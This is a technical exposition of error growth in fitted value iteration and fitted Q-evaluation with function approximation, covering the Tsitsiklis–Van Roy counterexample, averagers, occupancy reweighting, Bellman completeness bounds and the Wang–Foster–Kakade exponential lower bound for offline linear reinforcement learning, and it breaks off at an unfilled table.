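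In an earlier counterexample by Bertsekas, the fitted weights converged to a poor estimate even though the class contained a good one. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give an example in which the class contains the exact value function, yet the weights never converge. They add that in similar examples with several actions, the method can produce poor decisions.

### The same multiplier over a finite horizon

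The original example runs forever and starts from an arbitrary weight. FVI over H steps starts from the correct value after step H, which is zero, so with unlimited data it would be exact at every step. With limited data the fits are slightly off, and the multiplier then scales those errors.

To see how much this costs, let γ = 1 and let every reward be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true values are still zero. The learner has n fresh samples from each state at each step, and r̄₁ and r̄₂ are the average rewards it observes in the two states. The regression at step h then gives

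wₕ = (6/5) · wₕ₊₁ + (r̄₁ + 2r̄₂)/5

The amplification factor is 6/5, and the last term is new noise with variance 1/(5n). Each step back multiplies the variance inherited from later steps by 1.44, so over H steps it adds up to

variance of w₁ = (1.44^H − 1) / (2.2n)

If the estimated value of x₂ at step 1, which is 2w₁, is to have a standard deviation of ε, the learner needs about

n = 1.82 · (1.44^H − 1) / ε²

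samples per state per step. Once H is more than a few steps, extending the horizon by 20 steps multiplies this number by about 1,470, and extending it by 50 steps multiplies it by about 83 million. The table gives n for ε = 0.1, next to two methods that avoid the growth.

| Horizon H | FVI, both states weighted equally | FVI, states weighted by visits | Regression on complete returns |
|---|---|---|---|
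| 10 | 6,800 | 1,400 | 800 |
| 20 | 267,000 | 2,800 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 15 billion | 7,100 | 4,000 |

In the last column, n is the number of runs from each state. Each run takes H transitions, so all three columns use the same number of transitions for a given n. The number of samples required grows more slowly than in the two-chain problem, where it quadruples with each extra step, and a practitioner might not notice the growth at a horizon of 10. Like the two-chain bound, this result is specific to the algorithm, and a bound on every method that uses linear features needs a different construction.

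### Where the growth comes from

Take γ = 1 and w = 1, so the estimate is (1, 2) for the two states. The exact backup is (2, 2), and the regression returns (1.2, 2.4). There are two natural ways to measure the error along the way:

| | Before | After the backup | After the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Root mean squared error over the data | 1.58 | 2 | 1.90 |

The backup does not increase the largest error, but the regression increases it by a fifth. The backup increases the root mean squared error over the data by 26 per cent, and the regression then shrinks it, as it must for a convex class that contains the truth. Each step avoids increasing one of the two measures, but alternating them multiplies both by 1.2 per iteration.

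Half of the data come from x₁, but every backup uses only the value at x₂, which it copies to both states as the target. A weight of 2 would match the target at x₁ and a weight of 1 would match it at x₂, so the regression gives a weight between them, 1.2. This raises the value at x₂, which the next backup uses.

If x₁ carries a share p of the regression weight instead of one half, the same derivation gives an amplification factor of

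k = (4 − 2p) / (4 − 3p)

The factor k is 2 when all the weight is on x₁, 1.2 when the states count equally, and 1 when all the weight is on x₂. Suppose a run begins in either state with probability 1/2. From step 2 onwards it is always in x₂. Weighting each regression by these visits gives k = 1.2 at step 1 and k = 1 at steps 2 to H. The errors then add up instead of compounding, and the sample requirement in the table's third column grows in proportion to H.

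The argument holds for any fixed policy. Let μₕ be the distribution of states the policy visits at step h. A backup replaces the errors at the next states with their average, and averaging cannot increase a mean square. The next states have distribution μₕ₊₁, so the root mean squared error under μₕ after the backup is no larger than the error under μₕ₊₁ before it. A regression weighted by μₕ, onto a convex class that contains the true values, does not increase the error either. The amplification factor is therefore at most 1 at every step, even without Bellman completeness.

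*Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) states the general principle that, for discounted problems, the combined update is still a contraction if the fitting step does not expand distances in the norm in which the backup contracts them. We can therefore repair FVI in two ways, either by keeping the largest error as the measure and restricting the fitting method, or by keeping least squares and changing the weights.

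### Restricting the fit to averages

In the two-state example with equal weights, the fitted value of x₂ is 0.4 times the target at x₁ plus 0.8 times the target at x₂. The coefficients sum to 1.2, which is the amplification factor. The approximators in Gordon's 1995 convergence proof, which he called averagers, avoid this amplification because their coefficients are non-negative and sum to one.

According to Gordon's *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning*, fitted Q-iteration converges to a unique answer if the fitting step never increases the largest difference between two functions. The error of that answer is bounded if the fitting step also leaves the true Q-function nearly unchanged. The argument extends to undiscounted problems in which every policy eventually reaches a terminal state, provided that differences are measured in a weighted maximum norm.

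State aggregation, the simplest averager, sorts states into groups and gives each group one value. In the same paper as their counterexample, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved a convergence theorem for it. The error in the final values is at most the largest spread of true values within a group, divided by 1 − γ, and they show that some problem attains this bound. With the discount factor of 0.9999 they used to train a Tetris player, a spread of one row allows an error of up to 10,000 rows. They call this "a severe weakness" of the bound, but expect real applications to come near it only rarely. The theorem guarantees stability, but accuracy depends on the choice of groups.

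Averagers also need many parameters. They interpolate between a finite set of anchor points, and *Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration* points out that the number of anchor points may have to grow exponentially with the dimension of the state. A grid with ten points along each of eight dimensions has 100 million points. An averager can therefore replace exponential dependence on the horizon with exponential dependence on the state dimension.

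*Convergent Fitted Value Iteration with Linear Function Approximation* introduces expansion-constrained ordinary least squares, which fits a linear function by least squares under the constraint that the fitting step must not expand the largest error. This permits a larger set of approximators than the averagers, including some with negative coefficients. In the two-state example, the constraint requires the absolute values of the coefficients in the formula for w_new to sum to at most 1/2. With both targets equal to 2w, the new weight cannot exceed w.

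### Weighting by visits while the policy runs

The weighting in temporal-difference learning (TD) depends on how it collects data. After each transition, TD moves the estimate for the current state a small distance towards the reward plus the estimate for the next state. If the data come from one long run of the policy being evaluated, TD weights each state by how often the policy visits it.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that this converges with probability 1 for linear function classes. The run must visit every state with a stable long-run frequency, the features must be linearly independent, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. The error of the limit, weighted by those frequencies, is at most

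(1 − λγ) / (1 − γ)

times the error of the best function in the class. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the targets rely on observed rewards instead of estimates. For γ = 0.9, the factor is 10 at λ = 0, where targets use a single reward, and falls towards 1 as λ rises.

The two-state chain violates the first condition because a run never returns to x₁. If x₂ leads back to x₁ one time in ten, the condition holds, and a run spends 1/11 of its time in x₁. The fitted update then multiplies w by 40/41 even at γ = 1 if each state is weighted by how often a run visits it, but by 1.16 if the states are weighted equally.

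Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also report a converse. For any sampling distribution other than the long-run frequencies, there is a chain with those frequencies and a linear class for which one-step TD diverges. This includes sampling every state evenly. Convergence also depends on linearity, since they constructed a smooth nonlinear class for which TD diverges even when it follows the chain's own trajectory. They described this class as somewhat contrived and left open whether standard neural networks could behave the same way.

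These results concern a fixed policy. Part of the argument still holds when the learner makes simple decisions, as in optimal stopping, where the only choice is whether to stop and collect a payoff or let the process continue. Taking the larger of a known payoff and an estimated continuation value cannot widen the gap between two estimates at any state. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* uses this to show that fitted value iteration for optimal stopping has a well-defined solution under a weighting in which the continuation backup contracts.

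With more general decisions, the visits change whenever the policy does. Gordon gives an example for sarsa, a version of TD that learns action values while acting on them. A single choice leads to one of two paths, and state aggregation forces later moves with expected costs of 1 and 2 to share one fitted value. When the path with the lower-cost move looks better, the learner takes it more often and the shared value falls. When the other path looks better, the shared value rises. Because the two first choices always have the same expected backed-up value, each looks better infinitely often, and the shared value oscillates forever. The values stay bounded because the fit is an averager, but the weighting by visits keeps changing.

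### Reweighting a fixed dataset

A learner with a log of past decisions cannot choose which states it visits, but it can reweight the samples. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, by Lars van der Laan and Nathan Kallus, applies this to FQE in discounted problems by weighting each squared error and leaving the targets unchanged.

The weight compares two distributions over state-action pairs. The first is the data distribution. The second, the occupancy d, describes where the target policy goes if runs start from the states in the data and end after each step with probability 1 − β. The weight of a pair is its share in d divided by its share in the data. At any moment, a run under d has either just started or has come from an earlier pair, so

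d = (1 − β) · (starting distribution) + β · (distribution one step after d)

It follows that the distribution one step after d is nowhere larger than d/β. A mean squared error at the next pairs is therefore at most 1/β times the mean squared error under d, and the discount multiplies the error itself by γ. For a closed convex class, each round of weighted FQE then multiplies differences between functions by at most

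γ/√β

This is below 1 whenever β lies between γ² and 1. Choosing β = γ gives √γ.

In the two-state example, with data split equally between the states, x₁ makes up (1 − β)/2 of the occupancy. For β = γ = 0.9 that is 5 per cent, and each round multiplies w by 0.912, which is below the guaranteed bound of 0.949. Without the reweighting, each round multiplies w by 1.08. At γ = 1 no choice of β satisfies the condition, so undiscounted problems need separate weights for each step, as in the calculation above.

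With exact weights and unlimited data, the iteration converges to a function whose error is at most 1/(1 − γ/√β) times that of the best function in the class. If the class contains the true Q-function, the iteration converges to it, even if the class is not Bellman complete.

The weights do not help when a nonconvex function class causes the error to grow, as in the two-chain problem. Van der Laan and Kallus's theorem requires a convex class, which excludes ordinary neural networks of fixed width.

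### When the weights are estimates

Nobody knows the occupancy in practice, so the learner has to estimate the weights from the same kind of data. The finite-sample theorem assumes bounded rewards and functions, independent transitions, and weights estimated on a separate sample. The true and estimated weights must stay below some ceiling κ, and the estimated weights must not come close to ignoring differences between functions that matter under d. Up to constants, the error that one regression adds is then at most

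√κ · (ordinary regression error) + (relative error of the weights) × (largest gap between a backup and its best fit)

The total error after K rounds consists of a starting term that shrinks geometrically, a term for how well the function class can represent the true Q-function, and the accumulated effect of these two.

Because the second term is a product, the weights need to be accurate only where the class fits backups badly. Under Bellman completeness the gap is zero, so any weights within the theorem's limits work. Ordinary FQE is equivalent to setting all the estimated weights to 1, so its relative weight error is the mismatch between the data and the policy. That error doesn't shrink as the sample grows, whereas the error of an estimated weight can.

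If the class contains the true Q-function, the gap also disappears near that function, and the theorem gives a better rate. The weight error then contributes in proportion to its 1/(1 − α) power, where α depends on how smooth the functions in the class are. At α = 1/2, halving the weight error cuts its contribution to a quarter. For linear classes, weight error slightly weakens the contraction, and the guarantee holds as long as the contraction factor stays below 1.

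In the two-state example with γ = 0.99, the correct share of x₁ is 0.5 per cent, but the iteration is stable as long as the estimated share is below about 3.9 per cent, almost eight times the correct value. In the finite-horizon version with γ = 1, the correct share after step 1 is zero, and any mistaken share p multiplies the error by slightly more than 1 at each step. Over H steps the error grows by a factor of about e^(pH/4), so a share of 4/H multiplies it by roughly 2.7. At a horizon of 50, that share is 8 per cent, which is still tolerable, but the weights must be more accurate as the horizon grows.

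Van der Laan and Kallus estimate the weights with fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE), which repeatedly applies the balance equation for d to a class of candidate ratios, without using rewards. The combined procedure converges to the right answer as the data grow if the data cover the policy's visits, one class contains the true ratio, and the other contains the true Q-function. This replaces completeness with a second realizability condition, on the ratio, which may be no easier to represent than the value function. Values of β closer to 1 strengthen the contraction, but they can make the weights more variable, and the bound on FORE's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − β) or its square root.

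Van der Laan and Kallus tested exact weights on small problems and estimated weights on a larger one. The small problems were an adaptation of Leemon Baird's 1995 seven-state example and randomly generated decision problems with few possible next states. On these problems, unweighted FQE converged slowly or diverged when the data did not match the policy, while FQE with exact weights remained stable.

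The larger problem was a simulated pole-balancing task that restarts after each failure, with 25,000 transitions in each of 50 datasets and β = γ = 0.98. Estimated weights reduced the average error in the policy's value from 6.000 to 5.148, or 14.2 per cent, and gave a smaller error in 44 of the 50 datasets. The weighted data had a median effective sample size of 76 per cent, which suggests that the target policy visited much the same states as the policy that collected the data. The unweighted method did not break down on this task, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well estimated weights work when errors grow exponentially.

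## The older guarantees: when errors add up instead of multiplying

Averaging and reweighting stabilise FVI by changing the fitting step. The older guarantees keep that step unchanged and add a term to the error bound for how far the function class is from Bellman completeness. Munos and Szepesvári (2008) proved such a bound in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, for a learner with a simulator in discounted problems with finitely many actions and possibly infinitely many states.

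### A bound with four terms

The algorithm runs for K rounds. In each round, it draws N states from a distribution μ that the user chooses. For every action in each state, it samples M rewards and next states from the simulator and averages r + γf(s′) over them, where f is the current value estimate. The largest average in each state becomes that state's target, and the algorithm fits the next function to the N targets by least squares. After the last round, it acts greedily on the final function.

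With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most the sum of four terms. Logarithmic factors are left out of the last two:

1. approximation error: (2γ / (1−γ)²) · √C · b
2. initial error: a constant times γ^K · V
3. error from sampling states: a constant times (D/N)^(1/4)
4. error from sampling next states: a constant times (1/M)^(1/2)

Here b is the inherent Bellman error, V is the largest possible value, and D measures the richness of the class. For a linear class, D is the number of weights plus one. The coefficient C compares the distribution of states that policies reach to μ, discounting later steps.

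The initial error comes from the arbitrary first function and shrinks quickly, by a factor of 100 in 44 rounds at γ = 0.9. Halving both sampling errors takes 16 times as many states and 4 times as many next states, so 64 times as many samples per round. The fourth term arises because the largest of several noisy averages tends to exceed the largest true average, and only more samples per action reduce that bias.

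The approximation error does not depend on N, M or K. At γ = 0.9 and C = 4 its multiplier is 360, so an inherent Bellman error of 0.001 allows a loss of 0.36 however much data the learner collects. The multiplier grows only with the square of 1/(1−γ), which plays the role of the horizon in discounted problems.

The bound is also consistent with the examples in which FVI diverges. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state problem, backing up the function with weight w gives 2γw in both states. The root mean squared distance from this backup to the nearest function in the class is about 0.63γ|w|. Since w can be any number, the inherent Bellman error is infinite, so the bound correctly allows for divergence, as Munos and Szepesvári note.

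"Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration" tests the method on a replacement problem with a known solution. The state is the wear on a product, such as the mileage of a car. At each step the owner either keeps the product and pays four times its wear in maintenance, or replaces it for 30. With γ = 0.6, the best policy replaces the product once its wear passes about 4.87. The function class consists of polynomials, and the sampling distribution μ is uniform on wear between 0 and 10.

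With 100 states, 10 next states per action and 20 rounds, the error in the fitted values fell as the polynomial degree rose, then climbed as high-degree polynomials fitted the noise. More states or more next states reduced this overfitting. A second experiment compared drawing fresh samples in every round with reusing one set throughout, keeping the total number of samples equal. Reuse made the errors much less variable and added little bias. At γ = 0.6, a reward ten steps away counts for only 0.6 per cent of an immediate one, so neither experiment can show how errors behave over a long horizon.

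### A faster rate for fitted Q-iteration

Chen and Jiang proved a bound for FQI on a fixed dataset of n samples, with a finite, complete class of |F| candidates. After enough rounds the loss is at most εV, with probability at least 1 − δ, when n is of the order

C · ln(|F|/δ) / ( ε² (1−γ)⁴ )

Halving ε now takes four times the data instead of 64 times, partly because FQI's targets are unbiased and partly because of a finer analysis of the regression. This analysis compares the squared errors of a candidate g and the true backup Tf on each sample. The difference has mean ‖g − Tf‖² and variance at most 4V²‖g − Tf‖², so the comparison becomes less noisy as g approaches Tf. A wrong candidate can therefore have a lower total squared error than Tf only if ‖g − Tf‖² is of order V² ln(|F|/δ)/n or less.

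If the class is incomplete, the bound gains the term 2√C · b/(1−γ)² and a cross term. The cross term is a geometric mean of the sampling and approximation errors, so it never exceeds the larger of them. As in the 2008 bound, the approximation term remains as n goes to infinity.

### Why the errors add

The finite-horizon version takes only a few lines to derive, and it shows why nothing multiplies. Let f₁, …, f_H be the functions that FQI has fitted, with zero after step H, and let π̂ be the policy that takes the action with the largest fitted value. The one-step error at step h is the gap between the fitted function and the backup that the regression aimed at:

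eₕ = fₕ − Tₕfₕ₊₁

Let v̂ be the fitted value of the start state under π̂, which is the learner's own forecast of its total reward. Follow π̂ from the start. The value f₁ equals e₁, plus the average reward, plus the average of the largest fitted value at the next state. Since π̂ takes the action with that largest value, the last part is f₂ at the pair π̂ visits next. Substituting for f₂, then f₃, and so on gives

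v̂ − J(π̂) = Σₕ E_π̂[eₕ]

where J is a policy's average total reward. Jiang and Xie call this telescoping. Now follow the best policy π⋆ instead. Its actions need not have the largest fitted values, so the same substitution gives an inequality, v̂ ≥ J(π⋆) + Σₕ E_π⋆[eₕ]. Subtracting one from the other leaves

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ Σₕ E_π̂[eₕ] − Σₕ E_π⋆[eₕ]

The loss is at most a sum of one-step errors, each averaged over the pairs that one of the two policies visits.

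The regressions control these errors on the data, not on the policies' visits, and this is where concentrability comes in. The average of an error is at most its root mean square, and a policy visits any pair at most C times as often as the data contain it. So |E_π[eₕ]| is at most √C · ‖eₕ‖, where the double bars denote the root mean square over the data at step h, and

loss ≤ 2√C · ( ‖e₁‖ + … + ‖e_H‖ )

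Each error is multiplied by √C only once. A cruder proof would bound the value error on the data at step h by the value error on the data at step h + 1, and each change of distribution could introduce a factor of up to √C. With C = 10 and H = 20, the 19 factors could multiply to about 3 billion.

Completeness keeps the individual terms small, because every regression then has the right answer among its candidates. With n fresh samples per step and targets between 0 and 1, Chen and Jiang's regression lemma then gives

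‖eₕ‖² ≤ (56/3) · ln(H|F|/δ) / n

at all H steps together, with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose that C = 10, that each step has 1,000 candidates, and that the learner wants a loss of at most 0.1 with probability 95 per cent. Solving for n gives the middle column of the table. For comparison, the last column repeats the sample sizes below which FVI can fail on the two-chain problem at ε = 0.1.

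| Horizon H | Samples per step that suffice with a complete class | Samples per state below which FVI can fail on the two chains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 million | 3.3 million |
| 20 | 385 million | 3.4 trillion |
| 40 | 1.6 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |

The constants in the middle column are loose, so its number for H = 10 is the larger of the two. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the number in that column by slightly more than 4. In the discounted bound, doubling 1/(1−γ) multiplies n by 16. The learner in the discounted problem uses its final function at every step of the run, so that function's accumulated error adds to the learner's loss each time. In the finite-horizon problem, the learner uses a separate function for each step.

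### The two chains under the old bound

The lower bound of Dann and colleagues and these upper bounds look contradictory until one puts the two-chain problem into the sum of one-step errors. At every step h before the last, the backup of the bad function lies midway between the two candidates for chain b, ε/2^h from each. If the learner keeps choosing the bad function, this miss is the one-step error. At step H the only error is the initial one, ε/2^(H−1), which comes from the coin flips. The sum is

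ε/2 + ε/4 + … + ε/2^(H−1) + ε/2^(H−1) = ε

and ε is exactly what the learner loses by choosing chain b. With ε = 0.1 and H = 4, the terms are 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and 0.0125.

Every one-step error on chain a is zero, so the inequality for the loss holds with equality here. The conversion to the data adds no slack either. Half the data at each step come from chain b, so C = 2, and the factor √2 exactly cancels the averaging over two states. The only slack comes from the factor 2 in front, which also allows for errors along the best policy's path. The final bound is therefore 2ε, while the true loss is ε.

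A bound that uses only the largest misfit is much weaker. The largest misfit is ε/2, at step 1, and using it in the bound at all H − 1 steps gives (H − 1)ε. At H = 20 and ε = 0.1 that is 1.9, which exceeds 1, the most any policy can earn. So the older theory gives an accurate bound for this example only if it keeps a separate misfit for each step.

At H = 20, sampling contributes 0.0000002 of the total loss of 0.1, and the misfits contribute the rest. The misfits in the upper bound are a fixed property of the class, so the bound stays near 2ε for every n. The actual loss falls to zero because the class contains the true value function, but this happens reliably only when n is of the order of 4^H/ε². The two results therefore concern different levels of accuracy. With a modest amount of data, FVI loses no more than about the sum of its misfits, but doing better than that with an incomplete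 class can require exponentially many samples.

The same sum also describes errors that multiply, which happens when each new one-step error is proportional to the total so far. On the two chains, each new error equals the sum of all the errors at later steps, so the total doubles. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's problem with equal weights, the new error at the second state is one fifth of the error carried over to it, so the total grows by a factor of 1.2. Under completeness, the new error depends only on sampling noise, which does not grow with the errors already made.

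Murphy's 2005 finite-horizon analysis has no term for inherent Bellman error. Munos and Szepesvári report that it relies on adding the optimal value function to the function class, and that its sample size is exponential in the horizon and proportional to 1/ε⁴. Murphy's data come from complete runs instead of even samples of each state, so this exponential growth may have a different cause from that in fitted value iteration.

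### An exponential inside the coefficient C

A sample size proportional to C is polynomial in the horizon only if C is. In Chen and Jiang's tree, C is at least |A|^H, where |A| is the number of actions per step. With two actions and H = 20, replacing C = 10 with C = 2^20 in the worked example raises the requirement from 385 million to about 40 trillion samples per step. The guarantee is still valid, but its formula doesn't show the exponential dependence on H because that dependence is inside C.

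Munos and Szepesvári define their coefficient in a way that makes the growth visible. Let c(m) be the largest factor by which the state distribution after m steps, under any sequence of policies, can exceed μ. Then

C = (1−γ)² · Σ m · γ^(m−1) · c(m)

with the sum over m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The discount can absorb exponential growth in c(m) up to a limit. If c(m) = g^m, the sum works out to C = (1−γ)²g/(1−γg)². At γ = 0.9, a growth rate of g = 1.05 gives C = 3.5 and g = 1.1 gives 110. From g = 1.12 upwards C is infinite. An infinite binary tree has g = 2 at best, so it fails this condition for every γ of 1/2 or more.

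Some large problems have a small C. For rich observations that come from a few hidden states, Chen and Jiang prove that some data distribution achieves a C no larger than the number of hidden states times the number of actions. With 50 hidden states and 4 actions, that is 200, however many distinct observations there are. The proof picks at most 50 visit distributions such that any other visit distribution is a combination of them with coefficients between −1 and 1. No policy can then visit a state more than 50 times as often as an even mixture of the chosen distributions does, and choosing actions uniformly multiplies this bound by 4. For problems of rank d, described below, Jiang and Xie give the analogous figure as d times the number of actions. Both results show that good data exist, but a particular log of past decisions may still be poor.

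### Classes that stay complete

Adding functions to a class can break completeness because any of them could become the next estimate, so the class must also contain the backup of each one.

Enlarging a function class can raise its inherent Bellman error, as an example with two doors and two rooms shows. The first door leads to the first room, the second door leads to the second room, and both rooms give a reward of 1. A class that gives the doors one shared value and the rooms one shared value, each between 0 and 1, is complete. If the class can also give the rooms separate values while the doors still share one, it contains the function that gives the rooms 0 and 1, whose backup gives the doors 0 and 1. The nearest shared value is 0.5, so the inherent Bellman error rises from 0 to 0.5. Allowing separate values for the doors too brings it back to 0. The inherent Bellman error is a worst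 case over the class, though. If the learner's estimates for the rooms are slightly off, a shared value for the doors averages the two errors and does no harm.

Chen and Jiang also analyse an algorithm that splits the two roles between a class F of candidate value functions and a class G of functions that fit their backups. For each f in F, the algorithm computes targets from f and measures how much better the best function in G predicts them than f does. It returns the f with the smallest gap. F only needs to contain the true value function, but G must contain the backup of every function in F. Adding functions to G cannot worsen the fit, although a larger G requires more data.

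A finite-horizon version of this algorithm solves the two-chain problem. F keeps the two original candidates at each step, G contains them plus the missing backups, and the algorithm adds up the squared gaps over the steps. A function that overstates chain b by ε at step 1 misses its own target by at least ε/2, because the target there is at most ε/2 too high. Its squared gap is therefore at least ε²/4, and one sample is enough to detect it because the transitions are deterministic. The true functions have no gap at steps 1 to H − 1, and at step H their squared gap is below ε/2^(H−1) even after a single coin flip. Both bounds omit a factor of one half for averaging over the two chains, which affects them equally. For ε = 0.1, one sample per state is enough at any horizon of 7 or more.

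The method still requires knowing which functions to put in G. Chen and Jiang show how to build G from a list of candidate models of the problem, provided the list includes the true one. F then consists of each model's optimal value function, and G consists of each model's backup of each of those functions. The logarithm of G's size is at most twice the logarithm of the list's size, so the sample bound hardly changes. But the algorithm must solve a minimisation with a maximisation inside it, and Jiang and Xie consider it unclear whether that is tractable with neural networks.

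Certain structures in the decision problem guarantee completeness for a simple class. One is low-rank dynamics, in which the probability of each next state is an inner product:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · ψ(s′)

Here φ and ψ are vectors of length d, and the average reward is also linear in φ. The average of any function g over next states is the inner product of φ(s, a) with a fixed vector, the sum of ψ(s′)g(s′) over s′. So the backup of every function, linear or not, is linear in φ, and the class of all linear functions of φ is complete. If the learner knows only that φ belongs to some set of feature maps, the union of their linear classes is also complete, because it contains every function that is linear in the true φ.

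For state aggregation, the guarantee comes from bisimulation, meaning that rewards and transitions match within each group. Chen and Jiang also cover approximate matches. Suppose the rewards of two states in the same group differ by at most x, and the absolute differences between their probabilities of moving to each group add up to at most y. If x and y are the smallest such numbers, the inherent Bellman error in the largest-gap sense is at least the larger of x/2 and γyV/4, and at most x/2 + γyV/4. With x = 0.1, y = 0.04, γ = 0.9 and V = 10, it is between 0.09 and 0.14.

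Smoothness gives a weaker guarantee. If rewards and transition probabilities change gradually with the state, the backup of any bounded function is also smooth, and Munos and Szepesvári calculate how smooth it is from those two rates of change. A class that approximates all smooth functions well therefore has a small inherent Bellman error. They use this to prove that the loss goes to zero if the class grows with the data at a suitable rate, though the number of samples may grow exponentially in the dimension of the state. They cite Chow and Tsitsiklis, who proved that every method needs on the order of 1/ε^d queries for a broad set of smooth problems in d dimensions.

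### What recent analyses still assume

In their 2025 survey, Jiang and Xie give a guarantee for FQI that assumes completeness and data that cover every policy the class can produce. The coverage condition comes from the sum of errors along the learned policy π̂. The data must cover π̂ as well as the best policy, and because π̂ depends on chance, the proof assumes coverage of all candidates.

The survey then describes a method that relaxes both conditions. For each policy, it keeps every candidate function that roughly satisfies the policy's Bellman equation on the data, and it scores the policy by the lowest value that any of them predicts. It returns the policy with the highest score. A badly covered policy may score too low, but it won't score too high if its true value function is in the class. The method therefore does as well as any well-covered policy for which completeness holds, and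 for all other policies it needs only realizability. However, it has to search over policies, which is much harder computationally than running FQI's regressions.

Other analyses usually still assume completeness or add a term to the error bound for its violation. Examples include the 2025 analysis of average-reward FQI and the 2026 bound for bootstrapped Bellman calibration.

The cost of a small violation depends on the data. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study linear functions of d known features, with b measured as the largest gap over all state-action pairs. When the data cover the whole state space, the loss of value iteration grows in proportion to b, times a polynomial in d and H. When the data cover only the policy to which the learner compares itself, they give an efficient algorithm whose loss is at most

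(coverage coefficient of that policy) · poly(d, H) · ( √b + 1/√n )

For b = 0.0001 the square root is 0.01, a hundred times larger. They also prove that no method can improve on the square root in general. The hard problems in their proof have two steps, two features and four actions, and the data cover the comparison policy well.

In a simplified version, step 2 has two actions, with features close to (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The data determine the reward weight on the second feature, which is 1, but not the weight on the first, which may be 1 or −1. Choosing an action at random cancels the first feature and earns about 1 on average. The second features of the two actions differ by a tiny amount b, so a learner that maximises the known part of the reward always picks the action with the larger one. If the first feature lowers that action's reward, the learner earns almost nothing.

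Choosing at random would solve this case. The full construction adds states whose second features differ by 2b, 4b and so on, up to about √b, and in the last of these, choosing at random loses about √b. A small inherent Bellman error forces the learner to behave similarly in neighbouring states, so it cannot choose at random at one end of the sequence and reliably pick the better action at the other. The algorithm that matches the bound adds random noise of about √b to the weights before picking an action.

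The lower bound uses a comparison policy that is not optimal, and Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss becomes proportional to b when the comparison policy is optimal. The result has no exponential dependence on the horizon, since the hard problems have only two steps and the algorithm's loss grows polynomially with H.

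## A fixed dataset with linear features

The lower bounds for the two chains and for the weights w and 2w apply to particular algorithms, and in both cases another method solves the problem with little data. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves a lower bound that applies to every method. Even under assumptions that would make ordinary regression easy, a learner with a fixed dataset and linear features needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon just to estimate the value of a given policy.

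### The theorem

With linear features, each candidate Q-function is the inner product of a known feature vector φ(s, a) of d numbers with a weight vector θ. Wang and colleagues assume two things:

1. Realizability for every policy: for each policy π and step h, some θ gives Q^π(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ at every pair.
2. Feature coverage: no feature vector is longer than 1, and at each step the matrix E[φφᵀ], averaged over the data, has smallest eigenvalue 1/d.

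The smallest eigenvalue is the average squared size of the data's features along the direction they cover least. The d eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of the features, which is at most 1, so the smallest is at best 1/d. The learner receives the data as separate transitions (s, a, r, s′), independently for each step.

For H = 1 the problem is ordinary linear regression, and these assumptions are enough. The squared error of the fitted weights is then of order d/n. For longer horizons, Theorem 4.1 runs as follows. Suppose the data satisfy feature coverage, and fix any algorithm that takes a policy and a feature map as input. Then there is a decision problem with deterministic transitions and realizability for every policy such that, for any policy π, the algorithm requires

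Ω( (d/2)^H )

samples to output the value of π up to a constant additive error with probability at least 0.9. The symbol Ω means "at least some fixed positive multiple of".

### Lanes and a hub

Let m = d/2. Each step of the hard problem has m + 1 states, which we can picture as m lanes and a hub. There are two actions, "stay" and "switch". From a lane, "stay" leads to the same lane at the next step and "switch" leads to the hub. From the hub, both actions lead to the hub again.

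The feature vector for switching in lane c has a 1 in position c, and the vector for staying in lane c has a 1 in position m + c. The hub's vector has 1/√m in each of the first m positions, whichever action the policy takes. All other entries are zero, so every feature vector has length 1.

The lanes pay nothing before the last step. At step H every lane pays +1 or −1 at random, with a small mean r₀. The hub pays fixed amounts: √m · r₀ at step H, and at each earlier step

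(√m − 1) · m^((H−h)/2) · r₀

These rewards make the values linear. At step H the hub is worth √m · r₀, and a switch at step H − 1 leads there, so switching is worth √m · r₀ in every lane. A linear function with those m values must assign the hub 1/√m times their sum at step H − 1, which is m · r₀. The hub's reward at that step makes up the difference between m · r₀ and the √m · r₀ it is worth at step H. The same happens at every earlier step, so the hub's value grows by a factor of √m per step and reaches m^(H/2) · r₀ at step 1. The policy affects only the value of staying, and a linear function can fit any such value because staying in each lane has its own feature position.

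For d = 8 and H = 3 there are four lanes, and the factor per step is 2. With r₀ = 1/8 the numbers are:

| Step | Average reward in a lane | Value of switching in a lane | Reward at the hub | Value of the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The dataset contains each lane equally often with each of the two actions, and it never contains the hub. The matrix E[φφᵀ] is then the identity divided by d, so the data cover all feature directions equally.

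### Two versions that look the same

The proof compares two versions of the problem, one with r₀ = 0 and one with r₀ = m^(−H/2). Every run starts at the hub. In the first version all average rewards are zero, so every policy has value 0, while in the second every policy has value 1. An estimate of this value that is off by less than 1/2 would therefore show which version produced the data.

Both versions have the same features, transitions and data distribution. The samples from steps 1 to H − 1 also have the same rewards, because the lanes give zero reward there. The hub's rewards differ, but the data doesn't include the hub. Only the ±1 rewards at step H can distinguish the versions, and their mean is 0 in one and m^(−H/2) in the other.

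The average of n such rewards has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The best test asks whether this average lies above or below the midpoint between the two means. To be right nine times out of ten in both versions, the midpoint must be at least 1.28 standard deviations from each mean, which requires

n ≈ 6.6 · (d/2)^H

samples from the last step. For d = 8 and H = 3 that is about 420. No cleverer method can do better, because any method that estimated the value accurately from fewer samples would also be a better test of which coin produced the rewards.

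| Horizon H | d = 4 | d = 8 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
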